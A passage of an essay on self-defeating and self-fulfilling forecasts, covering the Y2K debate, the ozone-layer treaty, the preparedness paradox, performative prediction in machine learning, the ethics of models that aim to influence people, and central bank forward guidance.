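His main evidence is that the unprepared did not suffer. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem. Many small firms also did nothing. The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* cites an October 1999 survey in which more than half of the American small businesses with vulnerable systems, up to 1.5 million employers, planned to ignore the threat. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reports that neither the government's small business agency nor the largest small business organisation received any panicked calls on the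 first working day of 2000.

Quiggin also thought that the evidence was available in time. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. No critical system failures were reported, even though many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year. He concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, and that most organisations should have fixed systems only when they failed.

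The argument from Italy holds only if Italy was unprotected. Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that the country's Y2K coordinator began checking with the main utilities late in 1999 and heard that they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies that relied on Italian electricity and telephones had apparently been working with the utilities without telling the government. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern in power grids and pipelines, so they could repair equipment in many countries.

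Starting late also made the work cheaper. Repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and Thomas says automated tools eventually cut this to a few pennies. Latecomers could also limit their checks to the types of equipment in which others had already found faults.

Suppose these borrowed repairs gave Italy a 70% chance of a quiet New Year even if the danger was real. Italy's quiet New Year should then lower the observer's estimate of the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 41%, rather than to 9%.

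Quiggin replied that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done the same instead of spending 12 billion Australian dollars. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but it depends on somebody having done the work first. Italy also spent money on the problem. Thomas quotes figures of $97 per telephone line for Italy in 1999, compared with $195 for the United States, which had also spent heavily in earlier years. Italy's experience suggests that a rich country could manage with much less money, but it does not show what would have happened if the country had spent nothing.

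Small firms offer a better comparison, because some skipped repairs that others using the same software had made. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists several examples. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had missed an upgrade could not open its accounts. The faults were real, but most firms could evidently fix them afterwards without being ruined, much as Quiggin had said.

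Many more failures probably went unrecorded. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Companies could easily hide minor failures such as a batch of wrong invoices, though no country could have hidden a national power cut.

### Setting the clocks forward

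Engineers could see what would have happened without repairs by setting an unrepaired system's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and letting it run. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant in 1998, the computers did not recognise the new date and shut down the reactor. A shutdown is usually the safe way for a reactor to fail, but a country that lost several power stations on a winter night would still have had a serious problem.

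Other tests showed that dangerous faults were rare in embedded systems. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and only 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault. The Senate committee reports that by the last months of 1999, tests implied a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips. A year earlier, forecasters had expected a rate of 2% to 3%, at least two thousand times as high.

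The tests undermined the most frightening predictions, which depended on chips failing everywhere at once. They gave much more support to the warnings about business software, where programmers found and corrected thousands of errors.

Waiting for systems to fail also works only if somebody notices the failure. People notice a bill for $91,250 immediately, but the Sheffield software went on producing plausible results, and nobody found the error until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

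Twenty-five years later, Quiggin, in *Y2K*, agreed that fixing critical systems had mattered. The rest of the spending remains in dispute, including checks on fax machines and microwave ovens. Neither the Australian nor the American government published a proper comparison of costs and benefits. A general collapse was probably never likely, and much of the checking was wasteful, but leaving large payment, payroll and hospital systems unrepaired would have caused far more trouble than actually occurred.

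### From a prediction to a treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres above. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which attacks ozone in two steps:

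Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Manufacturers objected that the theory was untested and that nobody had detected any loss of ozone. The second point was true at the time. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses grew. Meanwhile the predicted damage shrank as chemists revised their measurements of the reactions. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16%, but in 1984 it estimated only 2% to 4%.

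A year later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland had expected a slow, slight loss around the world, so their theory did not explain such a deep hole in one place. Some scientists blamed changes in the winds, and others the solar cycle. Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested in 1986 that reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds were converting chlorine into forms that would destroy ozone once sunlight returned in spring.

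These explanations made different predictions about the air inside the hole. In August and September 1987, researchers flew instruments into it from southern Chile. Ozone fell steeply where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) rose steeply, as the chlorine theory implied and the theories about wind and the sun did not.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the researchers announced those results. The treaty at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger, amendments turned this into an almost complete ban. The 1974 warning was right about which chemicals were responsible but did not predict where the worst damage would appear or how soon.

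### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Sunburn-causing radiation in the northern summer more than doubled by 2060.

The figures for the 2060s assume that nobody reacts to the loss of ozone, a weakness they share with projections of epidemic deaths that ignore people's reactions. Growth of 3% a year would multiply production about tenfold between 1987 and 2065, and governments would surely have acted before two thirds of the ozone had gone. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues avoided most of this problem in 2015 by estimating what the treaty had already achieved. In their simulation without the treaty, the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole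 formed over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011.

Both simulations estimate the effect of the treaty, which is larger than the effect of the 1974 prediction. The British station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, so its staff would probably have found the hole even if Molina and Rowland had published nothing. But without their theory, scientists would have taken longer to identify the cause, and more CFCs would have reached the stratosphere.

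The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 edition's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due on 31 December, according to NOAA, the American atmospheric agency.

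WMO (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. A single year's figure can mislead, because the hole's size also depends on the weather. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, therefore worked out at which heights and in which months ozone should recover if falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were responsible, and found that pattern in satellite records since 2005.

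### Evidence that separates the explanations

A quiet outcome is weak evidence of whether a danger was real, because it is almost as likely after a real danger as after an imaginary one. Telling the two apart requires evidence that is much more likely in one case than in the other.

Comparing people who acted with people who didn't can provide such evidence, as long as the first group's actions don't protect the second. This condition holds only partly for Italy. It doesn't hold at all for the ozone layer, because CFCs spread around the world wherever people release them.

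Researchers can get around this problem by measuring the steps between the cause and the harm. Suppose tests find serious faults in nine out of ten cases when a danger is real, but in only one out of ten when it is not. If a test finds faults, the observer's estimate that the danger was real rises from 47% after the quiet outcome alone to 89%. For ozone, scientists measured almost every step: they timed the reactions in laboratories, found the chlorine inside the hole, and still track the chemicals separately from the ozone.

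This monitoring can reveal cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the banned gas CFC-11 was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should have. Other researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions then fell. If officials had watched only the ozone hole, they might have waited decades for a clear sign of the problem.

A simulation can estimate the baseline outcome, but the estimate is credible only if the simulation also predicts other things correctly. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines tested ozone models by filling the stratosphere with fine droplets. In theory, such droplets make chlorine more destructive to ozone, and ozone fell to record lows over the next two years. Nobody has an equally well-tested model of how an economy behaves when its computers fail, so predictions that Y2K failures would spread from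 one industry to the next were largely guesswork.

For Y2K, engineers could do better than a simulation by running unrepaired software past midnight, but nobody systematically gathered the results. There will be another chance in January 2038, when the clocks in some older Unix systems pass the largest number they can store. Companies could keep unrepaired copies of a random sample of their systems, set the clocks forward and publish what breaks. That would show how much damage the repairs had prevented, at least in each system taken separately.

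### The preparedness paradox

When preparations prevent a disaster, people see only the cost and may decide the warning was foolish. Disaster planners call this the preparedness paradox.

In a CBS News poll on 2 January 2000, 63% of Americans credited the repairs for the lack of Y2K trouble, while 32% thought the problems had not been serious to begin with. Opinion seems to have shifted later. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K in October 2003, and more than 100 referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom and slump in equipment sales. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts' warnings about climate change.

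The paradox also works in reverse, since officials can claim credit for averting a danger that never existed. In February 2000 the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) said that hard work had "averted that crisis", and he could have said so whether or not it was true. Quiggin thinks this explains much of the overspending. A manager who ignored Y2K risked blame and lawsuits if anything failed, but one who spent too much could always cite the quiet outcome as proof of success.

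Fear of lawsuits may lead managers to prepare too much for a disaster, but the hope of re-election may lead governments to prepare too little. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

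Tornadoes make it easier to study whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, because a warning does not affect the tornado itself. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The regions may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their housing, but Joseph Trainor and colleagues later found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

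False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes than for tornadoes. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in South Carolina in 1996, after two storms had threatened the coast and come ashore elsewhere. Few gave the first false alarm as a reason for staying at home during the second storm. People can follow a hurricane on the news for days and see that it was a real storm that turned away, whereas after a tornado warning they may see nothing.

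Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people were less willing to prepare for a hurricane after learning that earlier ones had done no damage, but not if they also learned how close those storms had come to causing damage. If people respond to heeded warnings in the same way, publishing the faults that engineers found would do more to preserve trust than announcing that everything went well.

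## Whether forecasters should allow for the effect of publishing

A forecaster who knows that publication will change the outcome can publish the number that would be right if it were kept private, the number that will be right once people have reacted to it, or the number that leads to the best result.

Suppose an agency privately estimates that a bank has a 20% chance of failing this year. If the agency publishes a figure, depositors will react to it. Publishing 0% would reassure them and cut the real chance to 10%, and each point the agency adds to its figure adds 0.6 points to the real chance:

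R(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

| What the agency publishes | Real chance of failure afterwards | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, its private estimate | 22% | 0.172 |
| 25%, the figure that comes true | 25% | 0.188 |
| 0%, the figure that protects the bank best | 10% | 0.100 |

The last column is the squared difference between forecast and result, averaged over the two possible results, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0.

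If the agency says nothing, the chance stays at 20%. The only forecast that will prove right therefore makes the bank more likely to fail than silence would. Publishing 0% is best for the bank, but that forecast is false. Ortmann describes an economist who tries to stop a run by calling a bank stable while believing otherwise, and points out that this works only if depositors think the economist is being honest.

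### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

The agency could decide to publish the most accurate forecast, but accuracy can mean either calibration or low squared error. Only a forecast of 25% is calibrated, because it matches the failure rate that follows. A forecast of 0% has the smallest squared error, because a bank that seldom fails is easier to predict than one that fails a quarter of the time.

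In this example the forecast with the least error also happens to protect the bank. Suppose depositors react more strongly, so that each published percentage point adds 0.9 points to the real chance of failure. Publishing 0% would still keep that chance at 10%, but the forecast with no error is now 100%. An agency that cared only about accuracy would therefore announce that the bank was certain to fail, and the depositors would leave and cause the failure.

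In the extreme case, R(p) = p for every p, so whatever probability the agency publishes becomes the true one. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are then all perfectly calibrated. Expected squared error is higher for 50% but the same for 0% and 100%, even though the bank survives under one of those forecasts and fails under the other. To choose between them, the agency needs a view about whether the bank ought to survive.

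### Stable and optimal predictions

Juan Carlos Perdomo and three co-authors brought this problem into machine learning in 2020, calling it performative prediction. Their theory has separate terms for the two kinds of accuracy. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of a predictive model θ on data D, and let D(θ) be the data that appear once people use θ.

- A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller error on the data that θ* produces. In symbols, θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)).
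- A model is performatively optimal if it has the least error when each model faces the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

With the weaker reaction, the agency's stable forecast is 25% and its optimal forecast is 0%. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

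Forecasters often end up at a stable prediction without aiming for one, because they keep updating their models with new data. Suppose the agency replaces its forecast each year with the latest failure rate among similar banks. Its forecasts go from 20% to 22%, 23.2% and 23.9%, and settle at 25%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the general theorem. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

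ε < γ/β

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β is how much the slope of the error shifts when the data do. For squared error in this example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.6.

With the stronger reaction, ε is 0.9, so retraining still converges, but the result is disastrous. The forecasts rise from 20% to 28%, 35% and 42%, and eventually approach 100%. Each update corrects a real error in the one before. Similarly, the hospital in the radiotherapy example could update its model until the forecasts were right without making patients any better off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models produce never contradict their forecasts.

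An optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that anyone can test for stability with data from the model already in use, but confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish between reducing error by learning, which means predicting existing behavior better, and by steering, which means changing behavior so that it is easier to predict. Suppose the agency switches from publishing 25% to publishing 0%. If depositors behaved as before, its error would rise from 0.188 to 0.25. But the new forecast calms depositors and makes failures rarer, so the error falls to 0.10, entirely because of steering. A company with many customers could likewise improve its predictions by making those customers more predictable, whether or not the change was good for them.

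### What a calibrated forecast can leave out

Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecaster can cope with sudden jumps in how outcomes respond to a forecast by choosing forecasts partly at random. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past forecasts and outcomes, which is as fast as in ordinary prediction. The forecasts can also be right on average within many groups of people at once. Earlier work had assumed that outcomes respond smoothly to a forecast, which excluded cases such as a school that helps every pupil below a cut-off score. Perdomo's proof covers these cases, but it assumes that people go on responding in the same way while the forecaster learns.

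The paper's own example shows how useless calibrated forecasts can be. An event's real chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.25, the same as for guessing at coin tosses, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always publishing 0%, or always publishing 100%, would cut the error to 0.01. But the event would happen 1% of the time if the forecast were 0% and 99% of the time if it were 100%, so a forecaster who wanted to be more useful would again have to choose whether to make the event rare or nearly certain.

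### Is influence a legitimate purpose?

Philosophers have argued about that choice mainly in connection with COVID-19 models such as Report 9. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) start from the premise that governments use such models to guide action as well as to predict. If a model guides action well, fewer people will die than in its worst projection, so judging it only by comparing that projection with actual deaths would count its success as a failure. They conclude that a full assessment should also consider a model's effects. They compare the modeller to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking and drinking. Nobody calls the doctor incompetent if the patient stops and survives.

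Van Basshuysen and colleagues would consider a model's effects only when looking back on it. They say modellers should not build or choose a model for the reaction it will cause, a practice they call "wishful modelling".

Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that influencing people is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". They argue that reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits of public health measures outweigh the drawbacks. In a democracy, citizens and their governments should make that judgement, and they need estimates that do not already favour one answer. A modeller who picks a worst case to frighten people makes the decision for them without a mandate.

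The example of the doctor arguably supports their side. The doctor's warning is a conditional projection, so it is still true after the patient stops smoking, and it leaves the decision to him. Winsberg also distinguishes projections from predictions in an essay on pandemic models.

In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) thinks much of the disagreement over whether forecasts should aim to influence people is about definitions. Almost everyone will accept influence as a purpose if it includes giving people true information. If it doesn't, the purpose starts to look like permission to lie, which neither side defends.

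But conditional statements do not always solve the problem. In Ortmann's example, an economist says, correctly, that a run will begin if 10% of a bank's customers withdraw their money. If the economist keeps repeating this in public, customers may become so nervous that 5% is enough. Unlike a patient who decides for himself whether to smoke, a depositor cannot decide what the other depositors will do.

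Ortmann also objects to judging effects only afterwards. A modeller who can foresee that a model will do harm cannot reasonably pretend otherwise, and the doctor surely chose the warning because it might change the patient's mind. This objection seems right, so van Basshuysen and colleagues need a rule for effects that modellers can foresee.

Donal Khosrowi, one of their co-authors, later looked for one. According to Fybish and Susnjak's *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025), Khosrowi thinks that welcoming good effects may let values damage a model's credibility, while always correcting for effects may lose their benefits. Under his own principle, orthogonality, modellers should make the same choices whatever outcome they prefer. An analyst who wants the bank rescued and one who wants it closed should publish the same figure. The principle helps guard against deliberate distortion, and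 an agency could partly test whether analysts follow it by having those with opposite views work separately. But it does not determine the figure, since the two analysts could agree on either 20% or 25%. Ortmann adds that ignoring a foreseeable harm is also a value judgement.

Ortmann's own argument is about models that are already changing what they describe. Scientists can keep using such a model, say nothing, or replace it. Whichever they choose, they affect the outcome and decide something for people who have not agreed to it. Since scientists have to choose one of the three, Ortmann concludes that at least one must be justified, even though it is paternalistic.

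In a model called the tragedy of the commons, every country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. The philosopher Matthew Kopec worried that governments that accept this as a description of climate change will see no point in cutting emissions, and so make it true. Ortmann and Walter Veit therefore proposed that scholars emphasise other models, such as those in which countries deal with each other repeatedly or gain cheaper energy by giving up fossil fuels.

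The last step of the argument is weak because having to choose the least bad option doesn't justify hiding the reason for choosing it. Scholars could change models and say why. Ortmann replies that this is not always practical, as in a short summary for governments, but one sentence would often be enough. It is also hard to show that the model has discouraged any government from cutting emissions.

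In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that the danger is influence greater than the evidence justifies. A forecast's effect depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it, and whether it matters to them. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth turned negative in countries with public debt above 90% of national income, and politicians cited the result to defend spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon and colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in their analysis. Van Basshuysen proposes preventing any one forecaster or school of thought from dominating, even if the rival forecasts that replace it affect people more. That would help with bad forecasts but would not help the agency choose between 0% and 100% when each would come true, although competition might at least prevent one agency from making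 the choice alone.

### Forecasts and promises by central banks

Ortmann sees little wrong with influence that is open and backed by a mandate, and suggests that central banks may be allowed to publish predictions to steady inflation expectations. Central banks are unusual forecasters because they also set the interest rates they forecast, so they can influence people without misleading them by making a promise about future rates.

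In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and three other economists named two kinds of statement that central banks make about future interest rates. "Delphic" guidance, after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the rates the bank will probably set. "Odyssean" guidance commits the bank in advance, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Commitment is most useful when rates are near zero and can hardly fall further, because the bank can still encourage borrowing by promising to keep rates low even after the economy recovers. The bank will then be tempted to raise rates early, so the promise works only if people trust the bank to keep it.

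The same announcement can have opposite effects depending on how people interpret it. If a central bank says that interest rates will stay low for two years, a firm that takes this as a forecast of a weak economy may postpone hiring. Another firm may invest because it takes the statement as a promise of cheap loans even if business picks up. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve said that economic conditions would probably justify very low rates at least until mid-2013. Philippe Andrade and colleagues found that professional forecasters then largely agreed about future interest rates but disagreed about growth and inflation, as if some had taken the statement as bad news and others as a stimulus.

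In 2005 Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson found that the Federal Reserve's statements moved long-term bond yields more than its rate changes did. It is less clear which kind of guidance investors think they are hearing. Campbell and colleagues found that when the Federal Reserve signalled higher rates than investors expected, private forecasters tended to lower their forecasts of unemployment. Higher rates should raise unemployment, so the forecasters seem to have taken the signal as Delphic guidance that the economy was strong. Michael Bauer and Swanson later offered another explanation, that the Federal Reserve and the forecasters were reacting to the same good economic news.

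Households pay less attention to the distant future. In an experiment with more than 25,000 Americans, Olivier Coibion and colleagues found that information about interest rates this year and next changed people's expectations, but that information about later years had no additional effect.

People can also mistake a forecast for a promise. During 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said that it would not raise rates until inflation was sustainably within its target range, and that it did not expect this to happen before 2024. The first part was a commitment and the second a forecast. Inflation rose much sooner, and the bank began raising rates in May 2022. That November its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had acted on the guidance and regretted it. Some had overlooked the condition about inflation and taken out mortgages expecting low rates until 2024.
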